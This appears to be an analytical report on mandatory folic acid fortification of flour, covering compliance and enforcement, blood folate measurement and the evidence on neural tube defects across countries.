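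Import checks are especially important in Kenya, which makes no premix. The Kenya Bureau of Standards certifies premix suppliers and issues import permits, but development organizations told ATNi that the quality of imported premix was inconsistent and that Kenya needed better verification. Customs officials can also misclassify premix, which may add import duty to its price. For finished foods, a mandate has to cover imports as well as local production, as New Jersey's law does by applying to masa sold in the state as well as masa made there.

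Inspectors can also buy food from shops and test it. This comes closest to measuring what people eat, because the results reflect any loss of vitamins during transport and storage. But by the time a sample fails, people may already have bought other packets from the same batch, and it may be hard to tell whether the problem arose in the premix, the feeder or the warehouse.

After a failed test, Britain's new rules let inspectors issue an improvement notice, which Morey describes as more proportionate and efficient than criminal proceedings. Most British millers began adding folic acid during 2025, before the deadline.

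### What compliance surveys have found

Survey results vary widely, partly because some surveys count food with any added nutrients, while others count only food that meets the legal standard.

| Country and food | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, wheat flour | Samples meeting the rules for iron and zinc, 2017 | 27% | ATNi |
| Kenya, maize flour | Samples meeting the rules for iron, zinc and vitamin A, 2017 | 2% | ATNi |
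| Kenya, salt | Samples meeting the East African standard, 2017 | 38% | ATNi |
| Kenya, wheat flour | Share of the market with added iron and folic acid, 2025 | 66% | GAIN |
| India, wheat flour | Share with added nutrients (voluntary) | 1% | ATNi |
| Bangladesh, packaged oil | Share meeting the national standard | 98% | GAIN |
| Bangladesh, packaged salt | Share meeting the national standard | 88% | GAIN |

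Kenya's 2017 results are poor, but they are nine years old and do not include folic acid. They are still a useful indication of folic acid levels, because folic acid normally goes into the flour in the same premix as the other nutrients, so a mill that adds too little premix will usually add too little of all of them.

GAIN reports that the share of Kenya's wheat flour with added iron and folic acid rose from 29% in 2023 to 66% in 2025, and attributes the rise to stronger monitoring. ATNi gives a higher figure for fortified wheat flour, 84%. The sources may have used different years or definitions, and neither figure shows how much of the flour contained the full amount of added nutrients the law requires.

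India has no nationwide mandate for flour, so its 1% does not measure noncompliance. Its rice requirement applies to what the government distributes through welfare schemes. All of that rice was fortified in 2023–24, according to ATNi, before the suspension in February 2026. A government that buys the food itself can make fortification a condition of the contract, which is easier than policing thousands of private sellers. But the nutrients still degraded in storage.

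The Bangladeshi results are much better, but they cover only packaged products, so they cannot show whether oil and salt sold loose meet the same standards.

### Why enforcement is weak

Mills can save money by not complying, and their customers are unlikely to notice. People can't see or taste whether flour contains enough folic acid, and no one would trace a pregnancy affected by a neural tube defect to a particular bag. A mill that leaves out the vitamin therefore probably won't get the complaints it could expect if it sold flour with insects in it.

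The cost of premix puts companies that follow the rules at a disadvantage. A study cited by ATNi found that all large maize millers in Kenya fortify their flour, compared with 45% of medium-sized millers and 24% of small ones. One miller said that the informal sector supplies about 60% of the maize flour on the market and often ignores the rules, which allows it to charge less. The cheaper flour sells particularly in rural areas and urban slums, where people are most likely to lack vitamins.

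Regulators also have more places to inspect than they can handle. Many still use paper forms, and agencies that collect data at different points in the supply chain rarely share it, according to GAIN. The Kenyan findings rest partly on interviews with only ten companies and organizations, so they are more reliable on which problems exist than on how much each one matters. But similar complaints about cost, testing and oversight came from India, which has a very different system.

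Some governments are trying to make compliance cheaper. Ethiopia removed taxes on premix and feeders in March 2025. Ethiopia and Senegal have set up revolving funds, which buy premix in bulk so that companies don't need to pay large sums in foreign currency at once. Others are replacing paper records with digital systems. GAIN cites a review that found 125 digital tools in use in fortification, but this count does not show that the tools improved compliance.

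Programmes can also stop for political reasons. Egypt stopped fortifying the subsidized flour used for its baladi bread in 2014 and did not formally restart until March 2025. Babies conceived during the gap did not benefit from the programme, which could have reached an estimated 73 million people.

### Calculating effective coverage

Each of these gaps reduces the number of people who benefit. Effective coverage can be estimated by multiplying three shares:

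**effective coverage = share of people who eat the food × share of that food that is industrially milled × share of the milled food that is adequately fortified**

Coverage is the product of three shares, so one low share makes it low. If 90% of people eat a food, 90% of it comes from industrial mills and 90% of that is adequately fortified, coverage is 73%. If only 10% of the industrially milled food is adequately fortified, coverage falls to 8%.

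Kenyan maize flour is a real but rough example. Maize is the country's main staple, so the calculation below assumes that everyone eats it. If the informal sector supplies 60% of the flour, industrial mills supply at most 40%. The last share could be either of two ATNi figures: the 46% of maize flour that is fortified, or the 2% of 2017 samples that met the rules for all three nutrients tested.

| Case | Eat maize flour | Industrially milled | Fortified | Coverage |
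|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any added nutrients | 100% | 40% | 46% | 18% |
| Meets the standard for three nutrients | 100% | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Every industrial mill complies fully | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% |

The table applies the 46% to industrial flour, because it can hardly be a share of all maize flour if 60% comes from a sector that mostly doesn't fortify. The figure also matches the share of commercial mills that fortify, 47 out of about 103. If those are the larger mills, they probably produce more than 46% of the industrial flour, and coverage in the first row would be higher than 18%.

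Other errors work in the opposite direction. The 60% refers to flour on the market, but many families grow maize and take it to a local mill, so the industrial share of all the flour Kenyans eat is probably below 40%. The calculation also treats a share of flour as a share of people, although some people eat both kinds. The 0.8% is therefore only a rough indication of scale, and it may be out of date.

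The last row is the most useful for policy because it shows that even perfect compliance by industrial mills would leave at least 60% of Kenya's maize flour unfortified. To go further, Kenya would have to equip small mills to fortify, persuade people to buy packaged flour or put the nutrients in another food.

Kenya is not unusual in this. *Food Fortification Could Be Next Global Health Success Story*, an undated Food Fortification Initiative article from around 2018, gives averages for countries with mandates: fortified oil reached 51% of people, fortified wheat flour 26% and fortified maize flour 4%. The figures are too old to describe the present, but their order is what we would expect if mandates work best for foods made in large factories.

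### How much better compliance could add

According to GAIN's summary of a March 2026 analysis in The Lancet Global Health, fortification now prevents 7.0 billion "nutrient gaps" worldwide each year. Better compliance, stronger standards and expanded programmes could together raise that to 24.7 billion. The second figure is about three times the world's population, so the analysis must count a person who lacks several nutrients more than once.

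Some of the 17.7 billion additional gaps would come from countries that raise their required doses or start fortifying new foods, rather than from better compliance, but GAIN gives only the combined total. The estimate covers what people consume and does not predict how many birth defects or other illnesses would be prevented.

The annual cost would rise from $0.18 to $1.15 per person, more than six times as much for three and a half times the benefit. If both costs are averages over the same population, preventing each gap would cost about 80% more than it does now. That is still cheap, but the increase suggests that much of the easiest work is already done.

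## Blood folate as the first sign of effect

Even if every mill complies, someone has to check that the folic acid in the bread is getting into the people who eat it. Counting neural tube defects is a slow way to check, because they are rare. In a city with 10,000 births a year, the American rate before fortification would mean about 11 cases a year and the rate afterwards about 7, a difference that chance alone can easily produce from one year to the next. Blood tests can show an effect sooner, because every sample yields a measurement and folate levels respond within months.

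*Optimal Serum and Red Blood Cell Folate Concentrations in Women* (Cordero, Crider and colleagues, 2015), a summary of World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines, notes that most countries lack complete, accurate and timely records of birth defects. It advises governments to measure women's blood folate again at least 6 to 12 months after a programme starts.

### Serum and red cells

Laboratories measure folate in serum, the liquid left after blood has clotted, and in red blood cells. Serum folate rises soon after someone eats more of the vitamin and falls soon after they stop. Red-cell folate takes several months to rise, and *Review of Existing Models to Predict Reductions in Neural Tube Defects* describes it as the closest available approximation to how much folate an embryo is exposed to.

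Technicians usually calculate red-cell folate from a sample of whole blood by subtracting the part that belongs to the serum. Jones, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *National Diet and Nutrition Survey data reveal a decline in folate status*, give the formula:

**red-cell folate = (whole-blood folate − serum folate × (1 − haematocrit)) ÷ haematocrit**

The haematocrit is the share of the blood's volume that red cells take up, typically about 0.4. If whole blood contains 190 nanomoles of folate per litre (nmol/L) and serum contains 18, red-cell folate is (190 − 0.6 × 18) ÷ 0.4, or 448 nmol/L.

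In a Chinese trial, most women who took 400 micrograms of folic acid a day needed three to six months to reach a red-cell folate level of 1,000 nmol/L, and those who took 100 micrograms had not reached it after six months. A survey in the first months of a mandate could therefore miss much of the eventual rise in folate.

### When a new laboratory method looks like a new diet

The WHO recommends measuring blood folate with a microbiological assay, which relies on bacterial growth. *Association Between Lead Exposure and Red Blood Cell Folate Concentrations* describes how technicians add diluted blood to a liquid containing everything that *Lactobacillus rhamnosus* needs to grow except folate. After 45 hours they measure how cloudy the liquid has become. The more folate the blood contained, the more the bacteria grow and the cloudier the liquid becomes. Other methods use a protein that binds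 to folate, but it binds to some forms of the vitamin more strongly than others, and red cells contain many forms.

The American national health survey, NHANES, measured folate with a protein-binding method until 2006 and the microbiological assay from 2007. *Applying inappropriate cutpoints leads to misinterpretation of folate status* (Pfeiffer, Sternberg and colleagues, 2016) reports that the new method gave results about 40% higher for serum and 80% higher for red cells. *Estimation of trends in serum and RBC folate in the U.S. population* (2012) put all the results on the same scale and found that red-cell folate fell by 12% and serum folate by 17% between 1999 and 2010. The raw numbers would have shown a large jump in 2007, nine years after the mandate.

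Applying a cut-off to results from the wrong method causes the same problem. When Pfeiffer and colleagues tried this with a cut-off for possible deficiency, the share of people with low red-cell folate in 1999 to 2006, after the mandate, was 53% instead of 4.8%. That error would have made a successful programme look like a failure.

Even two microbiological laboratories can get different results if they calibrate the test with different forms of folate. The WHO recommends that women's red-cell folate be above 906 nmol/L, but the equivalent on the scale NHANES now uses is 748 nmol/L.

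Australia's 2011–12 national survey reported that over 99% of women of reproductive age had red cell folate above 906 nmol/L, but its method probably overestimated their levels. Hunt, Netting and colleagues (2020), in *Red Blood Cell Folate Likely Overestimated in Australian National Survey*, tested blood from 74 women in Adelaide with both the survey's protein-binding method and the microbiological assay. The average was 1,735 nmol/L by the survey's method and 942 by the microbiological assay. The microbiological assay placed 46% of the women below 906, while the survey's method placed none there. The two results for the same woman also agreed so poorly that no formula could reliably convert the survey's numbers.

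The 46% is itself too high, because the laboratory calibrated its assay in the same way as NHANES, so the matching threshold is 748. Hunt and colleagues report that 27% of the women fell below that. None of the women had recently taken folic acid supplements, so the 27% does not describe Australian women in general, but it still casts doubt on the survey's 99%.

### The end of folate deficiency in the United States

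Williams and colleagues report that after the American mandate, serum folate deficiency fell from 30% to less than 1% and red-cell deficiency from 6% to no measurable cases. Other publications give different rates for the period before the mandate. *Estimation of trends in serum and RBC folate in the U.S. population* gives 24% for serum and 3.5% for red cells, while CDC (2026) gives 6–8% for the whole population and 10–12% for women of reproductive age. The differences come partly from the choice of cut-off, method and age group. They hardly affect the conclusion, since deficiency practically disappeared in all three sources.

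Average red-cell folate among women aged 15 to 44 rose from 686 nmol/L in 1988–94 to 1,060 nmol/L in 1999–2010, according to figures cited in *U.S. women of childbearing age who are at possible increased risk* (Tinker, Hamner and colleagues, 2015). Wider use of supplements could explain part of the rise, but only 28.5% of women took a supplement containing folic acid in 2007–12. Fortified flour is a much better explanation, because low folate became rare in every demographic group.

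Ending deficiency does not guarantee that women have enough folate to protect a pregnancy, however. Doctors originally defined folate deficiency by the appearance of anaemia, and one common cut-off for red cell folate is 305 nmol/L. The WHO threshold for preventing neural tube defects is about three times as high.

### How folate levels predict risk

Until 2014 only one study had directly linked women's red-cell folate levels to different levels of risk of an affected pregnancy. Daly and colleagues measured red-cell folate in 84 Irish women with affected pregnancies and 266 others in the late 1980s. They estimated a risk of 66 per 10,000 births below 340 nmol/L and 8 per 10,000 above 906 nmol/L.

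In *Population red blood cell folate concentrations for prevention of neural tube defects* (2014), Crider, Devine and colleagues built a fuller curve by combining two Chinese studies. The pill campaign of 1993 to 1995 had recorded when women took folic acid and how their pregnancies ended, but not their red-cell folate. A later randomized trial had repeatedly measured folate in women taking 400 micrograms a day, but none of them was pregnant. The researchers used the trial to model how quickly red-cell folate rises, allowing for a common gene variant that lowers it. They then estimated the red-cell folate of each woman in the campaign at the stage of pregnancy when the neural tube closes, and compared those estimates with the 250 neural tube defects among 228,456 births.

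They found that the logarithm of the odds of a defect falls by 1.7 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of red-cell folate. Since the defects are rare, the odds are almost the same as the risk, and the result simplifies to:

**risk at level B = risk at level A × (B ÷ A)^−1.7**

At 500 nmol/L, the model's estimated risk is 25.4 per 10,000 births. Doubling folate to 1,000 nmol/L multiplies the risk by 2^−1.7, or about 0.31, which gives 7.8 per 10,000, close to the published estimate of 7.9. In a population with 100,000 births a year, that doubling would mean about 79 cases instead of 254.

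| Red-cell folate (nmol/L, WHO scale) | Predicted cases per 10,000 births | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25.4 | 20.8 to 31.2 |
| 700 | 14.4 | 12.2 to 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 6.5 to 9.3 |
| 1,200 | 5.8 | 4.6 to 7.1 |
| 1,400 | 4.5 | 3.4 to 5.6 |

The same increase in blood folate prevents far more neural tube defects when women start from a low level. Going from 500 to 700 nmol/L prevents 11 cases per 10,000 births, while going from 1,200 to 1,400 prevents about one. A programme that raises the average by giving more folate to women who already have plenty will therefore prevent few cases. Crider and colleagues suggest that folic acid probably can't lower the rate below 5 to 6 cases per 10,000, because some neural tube defects have other causes.

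The model's main weakness is that its folate levels are estimates. About 60% of the women in the campaign took no pills, so their estimated levels depended on their region and their probable genes. If northern and southern China differed in some other way that affects neural tube defects, that difference could appear in the model as an effect of folate.

The curve closely matches the Irish results, which came from measured folate in women with a different diet and ancestry. It also gives plausible rates for the United States of 13 cases per 10,000 before fortification and 5.9 after. The recorded rates, 10.8 and 6.8, are within the model's margins of error, but the recorded fall was 37%, smaller than the predicted 55%. The model seems more reliable for identifying dangerous folate levels than for forecasting how many cases a programme will prevent.

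The WHO's threshold of 906 nmol/L comes from the Irish study, and the Chinese model supports it. Cordero and colleagues report that the WHO made the threshold a strong recommendation while rating the evidence as low quality. The threshold is a convenient point on a smooth risk curve, so a woman at 900 nmol/L has almost the same predicted risk as one at 910.

### Women who are still below the threshold

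Williams and colleagues state that 21.6% of American women of childbearing age had red-cell folate of 1,000 nmol/L or less. The true share was probably higher, because Tinker and colleagues found 22.8% below 906 nmol/L in a survey of largely the same years, and every woman below 906 is also below 1,000.

Nearly half of American women got folic acid only from fortified grain, not from breakfast cereals or supplements. Of these women, 32.5% had blood folate below the WHO threshold, which is consistent with the FDA having chosen a cautious dose in 1996.

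The US government now has a public health target for blood folate. It wants 86.2% of women aged 15 to 44 to reach a threshold level, up from 82.6% in 2013–16, according to *Increase the proportion of women of childbearing age*, a page from the federal disease prevention office (ODPHP).

Britain is starting from a much lower level. Jones and colleagues found that the share of women aged 16 to 49 below the threshold rose from 69% in 2008–10 to 89% in 2016–19, while their average red-cell folate fell from 581 to 447 nmol/L. Part of this change could have been an artefact, because folate can break down and the whole-blood samples travelled by post at room temperature, with more of them arriving late over time. But the researchers excluded late samples from the final years, and serum folate, which they measured in chilled samples, also fell, so the decline was probably real.

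In the latest survey, for 2019 to 2023, 83% of women were below the threshold, according to *Low Folate Levels in Women & Importance of Folic Acid*, a page from the British spina bifida charity Shine. This figure is the best baseline for judging the new mandate.

The British data also give a reason not to read the Chinese curve too literally. After conversion to the right scale, the curve would predict about 15 cases per 10,000 at the average folate level of 2008–10 and 23 at the average level of 2016–19. Jones and colleagues cite a recorded rate of 12.4 per 10,000 pregnancies in England and Wales for 2008 to 2020. Women who plan a pregnancy often take supplements, so expectant mothers probably have more folate than the women in the survey, which may explain some of the gap.

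### Mandatory and voluntary fortification compared

Blood surveys also let researchers compare policies. Quinn and colleagues, at Oxford, combined 108 studies of more than 300,000 people and grouped the studies by the fortification policy in force. They used plasma folate, which is nearly the same as serum folate, because few laboratories can measure folate in red cells.

| Policy | Average plasma folate, any method (nmol/L) | Microbiological assay only (nmol/L) |
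|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 36 | 46 |
| Voluntary | 21 | 25 |
| None | 17 | 14 |

Average blood folate was about twice as high in populations with mandatory fortification as in those with none, or more than three times as high counting only results from the more reliable assay. Populations with voluntary fortification had averages much closer to those with no fortification than to those with a mandate. Every population with a mandate averaged more than 25 nmol/L, a level the researchers associate with a substantially lower risk, compared with 15% of those with voluntary fortification and 7% of those with none.

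These differences are not all due to policy. The mandatory group came mainly from the Americas and Australia, the voluntary group from Europe, and much of the last group from China, so diet, income and supplement use also differed. Six of the seven microbiological studies under a mandate were American, so the figure of 46 mostly reflects one country. The WHO has declined to set a threshold for serum folate, so the 25 nmol/L threshold has weaker support than the red-cell threshold.

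Changes over time within each region also suggest that voluntary fortification raises blood folate, but considerably less than mandatory fortification does. In Europe, average plasma folate rose from 15 to 21 nmol/L after the European Union set standards for voluntary fortification in 2006. In the Americas and Australia, it rose from 18 to 34 nmol/L after mandates began.

### When blood can stand in for births

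A government can use red-cell folate as an early substitute for birth-defect counts because trials had shown that folic acid prevents neural tube defects, and later research estimated how much the risk falls at each blood level. *Triple surveillance* argues on this basis that red-cell folate is an early marker of the effect itself as well as a sign of what women are eating. The argument holds for a whole population when folate is measured with a consistent method and is low enough that raising it would reduce the risk.

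AI providers can also measure intermediate results, such as how often a chatbot refers suicidal users to a crisis line. By the standard applied to red-cell folate, researchers would have to establish how referrals affect what users go on to do before the referral rate could serve as a proxy for harm prevented. This comparison is an inference that the nutrition researchers do not make.

Doctors cannot tell from a woman's red-cell folate whether her baby will have a neural tube defect. Even at 500 nmol/L, where the predicted risk is high, more than 99% of pregnancies would be unaffected. Red-cell folate is also not a test of whether fortification is safe. For example, a total folate figure does not separate out unmetabolised folic acid.

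The curve can also mislead researchers who apply it to a group unlike the ones they studied. Tinker and colleagues found average red-cell folate of 829 nmol/L among Black American women and 1,043 nmol/L among white women, on the NHANES scale. The curve therefore predicts more neural tube defects among Black women's babies, yet studies have not found a higher rate. The researchers suggest that Black women may need less folate because they rarely have the gene variant that lowers it and tend to have more vitamin B12. A health department that relied on blood folate alone would have concluded that Black women were at greater risk, and could have corrected that conclusion only by counting affected births.

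## Births with neural tube defects before and after the mandates

A folic acid mandate is meant to reduce the number of pregnancies with a neural tube defect, but those pregnancies are hard to count. Many women learn of the defect from a prenatal test, and some then end the pregnancy. A registry that covers only births misses those cases, so if prenatal testing becomes more common, the registry will record fewer defects even when just as many embryos develop them.

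### The American count

Williams and colleagues drew on 19 American registries and grouped them by how they handled prenatal diagnoses. Eight, including those in Georgia, New York and Puerto Rico, collected cases from prenatal clinics and similar sources, and counted stillbirths and terminations as well as live births. The other eleven, including California and Texas, did not systematically look for prenatal diagnoses. The researchers divided the number of spina bifida and anencephaly cases by the number of live births. They compared 1995–96 with 1999–2011 and left out the two years in between, when adding folic acid was optional.

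| Cases per 10,000 live births | 1995–96 | 1999–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| **Registries that counted prenatal diagnoses** | **10.7** | **7.0** |
| Spina bifida | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Anencephaly | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| **Registries that did not** | **6.7** | **5.3** |
| Spina bifida | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Anencephaly | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The combined rate fell by 35% in the registries that counted terminations, 21% in those that missed them and 28% across all 19. A rise in terminations cannot explain this, because the registries that missed them should then have recorded the larger fall. The gap between the two groups has no obvious single cause, since they cover different states and may have improved their methods at different times.

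To estimate how many cases the mandate prevented, Williams and colleagues used only the eight registries that counted prenatal diagnoses. They applied the rate in each period to the average number of births a year in the whole country:

**before: 3,895,542 births × 10.723 per 10,000 = 4,177 cases a year**

**after: 4,101,490 births × 6.951 per 10,000 = 2,851 cases a year**

**difference: 1,326 cases a year**

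The 95% confidence interval runs from 1,122 to 1,531. The subtraction slightly understates the effect because the later period had about 206,000 more births a year, which would have added some 221 cases at the old rate. Applying the old rate to the later number of births gives 4,398 expected cases, 1,547 more than the registries' rate implies. With the rounded rates of 10.7 and 7.0, the difference is 1,518. About 1,500 a year is therefore a better estimate of the reduction in cases due to the lower rate.

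The choice of registries affects the estimate far more than this correction does. The same method applied to the eleven registries without prenatal data gives only 417 cases a year. The higher estimate is more credible because it includes terminated pregnancies, but it rests on the assumptions that eight registries represent the whole country and that the mandate caused the entire fall.

Williams and colleagues estimate the direct lifetime cost of care at $560,000 for a child with spina bifida and $5,415 for one with anencephaly, who can live only briefly. From these figures, they estimate that the mandate saves about $508 million a year, nearly all of it by preventing spina bifida.

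Most of the fall came at once. In the registries with prenatal data, the rate was already down to 7.3 in 1999–2000, and over the next eleven years it moved between 6.4 and 7.6 without a clear trend. The rate fell among white, Black and Hispanic mothers but remained highest among Hispanic mothers. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that adding folic acid to corn masa flour would prevent about 40 more cases a year. That would add little to the number prevented nationally, but the benefit would go mostly to Hispanic mothers.

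### Larger falls where rates began high

Researchers in many other countries have made similar comparisons. In the table below, the Brazilian figures come from *Prevention of neural tube defects by the fortification of flour* (Santos, Lecca and colleagues, 2015), and the rest are those Westmark lists from the original studies. The methods differ, so the changes are easier to compare than the levels. For instance, the Nova Scotia figures include only open defects, in which no skin covers the exposed tissue.

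| Place | Before (per 10,000 births) | After (per 10,000 births) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland, Canada | 43.6 (1991–97) | 9.6 (1998–2001) | −78% |
| Nova Scotia, Canada | 25.8 (1991–97) | 11.7 (1998–2000) | −55% |
| Ontario, Canada | 11.3 (1994–97) | 5.8 (1998–2000) | −49% |
| Costa Rica | 9.8 (1996–98) | 4.8 (2003–12) | −51% |
| Chile | 17.1 (1999–2000) | 8.6 (2001–09) | −50% |
| Jordan | 18.5 (2000–01) | 9.5 (2005–06) | −49% |
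| Brazil, eight states | 7.9 (2001–04) | 5.5 (2005–14) | −30% |
| Peru, three cities | 12.1 (2001–05) | 10.1 (2006–10) | −17% |
| Australia | 12.8 (2006–08) | 11.2 (2009–11) | −13% |

Canada is especially informative because its provinces became subject to the same national rule at the same time but started with very different rates of neural tube defects. Newfoundland's rate, studied in *A comprehensive evaluation of food fortification with folic acid* (Liu, West and colleagues, 2004), fell from nearly four times Ontario's to less than twice Ontario's. Santos and colleagues cite a 46% fall for Canada as a whole.

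Fortification should produce this pattern of larger falls in provinces with higher initial rates if women there also had the least folate, because extra folate prevents the most cases where folate is lowest. Part of the fall in Newfoundland could still be chance, because the province is small and the later period covers only four years. However, the earlier rate is a seven-year average, so one unusually bad year cannot explain the fall.

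### Chile's long record

Researchers in a network of Latin American hospitals had counted spina bifida cases in Chile for almost two decades before mandatory fortification began there in 2000. The rate averaged 9.31 per 10,000 births in 1982–89 and 9.32 in 1990–2000, then fell to 4.77 in 2001–02.

Chile's rate of neural tube defects stayed low for too long to be a chance dip. The later study in the table found an average of 8.6 per 10,000 births over the nine years to 2009, half the rate in 1999–2000. Westmark objects that the low rate could have been temporary, because the Chilean figures varied so much from year to year that 1982 looked like 2001. That doubt was reasonable in 2002, before the later data were available.

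Another Chilean comparison, which continued to 2013, reported rates for boys and girls separately. Before the mandate, the rate was 18.9 per 10,000 for girls and 10.9 for boys. Afterwards it was about 5.5 for both. The gap between girls and boys also nearly disappeared in Argentina. Why girls benefited more is unclear, but any explanation for the declines other than fortification would also have to account for this difference.

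### Brazil and South Africa

Brazil has required folic acid in wheat and maize flour since June 2004. Santos and colleagues used official records of almost 18 million live births and 195,000 stillbirths, and included only states where officials registered more than 95% of births. After the mandate, the rate of neural tube defects fell by 23% among live births, 34% among stillbirths and 30% overall.

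The Brazilian records have two weaknesses that could distort the measured decline in opposite directions. Until 2006 the database of live births allowed only one diagnosis per baby, so some defects probably went unrecorded in babies with several problems. Since 2007 staff have been able to enter every diagnosis, which would raise the recorded rate after the mandate and hide part of any improvement. The records also leave out terminations. Abortion was illegal in Brazil, but courts sometimes allowed it for anencephaly, which could have exaggerated the 38% fall in that condition. The 24% fall in spina bifida is less open to this doubt.

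The rate fell most among teenage mothers, by 38%, from 9.4 to 5.9 per 10,000. Among women aged 20 to 34 it fell by 26%, from 7.0 to 5.2. Santos and colleagues suggest that teenagers may have diets that meet their needs less well and be less likely to take supplements, in which case a mandate should help them most.

The evidence from South Africa is more limited. *Status of prevention of neural tube defects post-folic acid fortification* (Kancherla, Randall and colleagues, 2024) reports a 30% fall in neural tube defects after the country's mandate began in October 2003. That figure comes from a study of 12 hospitals, in which spina bifida fell by 42% and anencephaly by 11%. Hospital studies can be misleading if doctors change where they send women with complicated pregnancies. South Africa has had a national reporting system for birth defects since 2006, but the only publication based on it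 found gross underreporting, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement has lasted.

### Small changes in Australia and Peru

Australia made folic acid mandatory in bread flour in 2009. The rate of neural tube defects fell from 12.8 per 10,000 before the mandate to 11.8 during the transition and 11.2 afterwards, but the change was not statistically significant. Thurston, Borman and Bower (2023), in *Mandatory fortification with folic acid for the prevention of neural tube defects*, nevertheless conclude that the mandate reduced neural tube defects. The early figures are compatible with a modest benefit but do not establish one, because they cover only the first 18 months after the transition.

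National totals also cannot show whether Indigenous Australian mothers benefited more than others. Such questions are hard to answer for a small group. In Brazil, the rate of neural tube defects among Indigenous newborns fell by 39%, but that figure is based on 13 cases before the mandate and 21 after it.

Peru is the main exception to the general pattern. The total rate in three cities fell by about 17%, but Keats, Neufeld and colleagues (2019) note in *Improved micronutrient status and health outcomes in low- and middle-income countries* that spina bifida appeared to rise. Better recording could explain the apparent rise, and spina bifida may not have fallen because too little folic acid reached women. The Peruvian result shows that a country cannot assume that passing the law will bring success, but without good data on recording and folic acid intake, it does not show that folic acid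 failed to work.

### What the pooled studies add

Keats and colleagues combined eight studies from low- and middle-income countries, covering 19.8 million births. The odds of a neural tube defect were 41% lower after fortification (95% confidence interval 30% to 51%). The odds of anencephaly fell by 51% and those of spina bifida by 34%. The researchers rated this evidence as moderate quality. Some of them worked for GAIN, which promotes fortification.

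A larger meta-analysis by Moges and colleagues (2026), which Westmark reviews in detail, covers 14 studies and 33 million people and found a 44% lower risk after mandates. Four of its studies include Chilean data, and three of those come from the same hospital network, so it counted some births more than once. Double counting makes the result look more precise than it is and gives Chile extra weight, but it does not by itself produce a fall in risk.

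Pooling reduces the role of chance, but the main problem with these studies is that they compare births after a mandate with births before it. If the risk of neural tube defects was already falling for some other reason, all 14 comparisons would overstate the mandate's effect.

The more useful reviews include other kinds of evidence. *Folate and global health umbrella review series, part 1* (Yoo, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed existing reviews of folate and health. In trials, supplements lowered the risk of neural tube defects by 69%, and studies of women's blood linked low folate to higher risk. Population studies of fortification were consistent with these findings. Yoo and colleagues describe the evidence that folate protects against these defects as strong. It is easier to defend that conclusion than an exact number of cases prevented by any mandate.

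### Were the rates already falling?

Westmark argues that neural tube defects were declining before the mandates in the United States, Canada and Australia. The American evidence comes from 16 states, where spina bifida fell from 5.9 per 10,000 births in 1984 to 3.2 in 1990. Murphy and Westmark (2020), in *Folic Acid Fortification and Neural Tube Defect Risk*, add that the numbers also fell in Britain, which had no mandate. These declines are a reason for caution, because anyone who compared the 1980s with the 2000s would credit fortification with improvements that came before it.

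An older downward trend is a poor explanation for the drop around 1998, because we would expect such a trend to continue. Instead, the American rate fell by about a third between 1995–96 and 1999–2000 and then stayed nearly level for a decade. In Chile, spina bifida had not declined over the two periods before the mandate. Wider prenatal testing and more terminations could have produced some of the American decline, since the 16-state figures count spina bifida at birth.

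Westmark also compares a rate of 29 per 10,000 in the Hungarian supplement trial that began in 1984 with an estimated 10 per 10,000 for Hungary in 2013, when the country still had no mandate. The first figure is based on only six cases. Its 95% interval, which accounts only for chance, runs from about 11 to 64, so the true decline could have been anything from slight to very large.

### Could rising incomes explain the falls?

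Countries often became richer between the two periods, and better food and medical care might prevent some neural tube defects without fortification. Westmark cites Chile's return to democracy in 1990 and its higher social spending, Costa Rica's shift from bananas and coffee to electronics and medical devices, and the recovery of Nova Scotia's fishing communities after the cod industry collapsed.

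The dates do not fit well with the explanation that rising living standards reduced these defects. According to Westmark's figures, Chile's national income grew from about $20 billion in 1982 to $78 billion in 2000, yet the average rate of spina bifida stayed the same. In 2001 and 2002, national income fell slightly and spina bifida halved. In the United States, national income rose from $9.6 trillion in 1999 to $15.6 trillion in 2011, while the rate of neural tube defects barely changed. Totals in current dollars are a crude measure of how well pregnant women live, but the objection relies on them.

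The falls are also too large for economic recovery to explain. Murphy and Westmark ranked countries by the share of national income that their governments spend on health, education and social protection. The average rate of neural tube defects was 16.1 per 10,000 in the lowest fifth of countries and 11.0 in the highest, a difference of 32%. A few years of economic recovery could therefore hardly have cut Newfoundland's rate by 78%.

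Another Canadian study, which Murphy and Westmark describe, provides an indirect check on whether fortification caused the fall in neural tube defects. It followed more than a million deliveries between 1990 and 2000 to see whether folic acid reduced pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. After fortification, open neural tube defects fell but pre-eclampsia did not. A general improvement in the health of pregnant women might have reduced both.

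Folic acid supplements are a more plausible alternative explanation than income, and they may account for some of the fall in North America. But health authorities had been recommending them for years before the mandates. For supplements to explain the whole fall, that advice would have to have become much more effective in the same year that the flour changed.

### Why Cochrane found very low certainty

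Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, published a review of folic acid in wheat and maize flour in 2019. Only one of the ten included studies reported neural tube defects, and it was not a randomised trial. The reviewers concluded that fortified wheat flour "may reduce the risk of neural tube defects", but Westmark stresses that they rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

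That rating describes how confident the reviewers were in the evidence they accepted, and it does not mean that fortification has no effect. Only one study in the review reported the outcome, so most of the national comparisons described above did not affect the rating. Keats and colleagues accepted simple before-and-after studies and gave a rating of moderate. The two reviews differ mainly in which studies they accepted.

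Cochrane's caution is justified for flour alone, since nobody has run a large randomised trial of fortified flour with birth defects as the outcome. But the randomised trials of folic acid tablets are also relevant to judging the policy. Although they cannot show how large the effect of flour will be, they make it much less likely that the falls after the mandates had nothing to do with folic acid.

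### The comparison of 186 countries

Murphy and Westmark tried to fix the main weakness of the before-and-after studies by comparing countries with and without fortification at the same time. Using data for 186 countries from the Food Fortification Initiative's website, they found an average of 13.30 neural tube defects per 10,000 births in the 70 countries that fortified at least one grain with folic acid and 13.32 in the 116 that did not. They concluded that national fortification was not associated with a significant decrease in these defects.

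Given the number of countries and the spread of their rates, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.8 cases per 10,000. An average reduction of a third, or more than four cases per 10,000, should have shown up clearly if the countries were otherwise alike and the data were sound.

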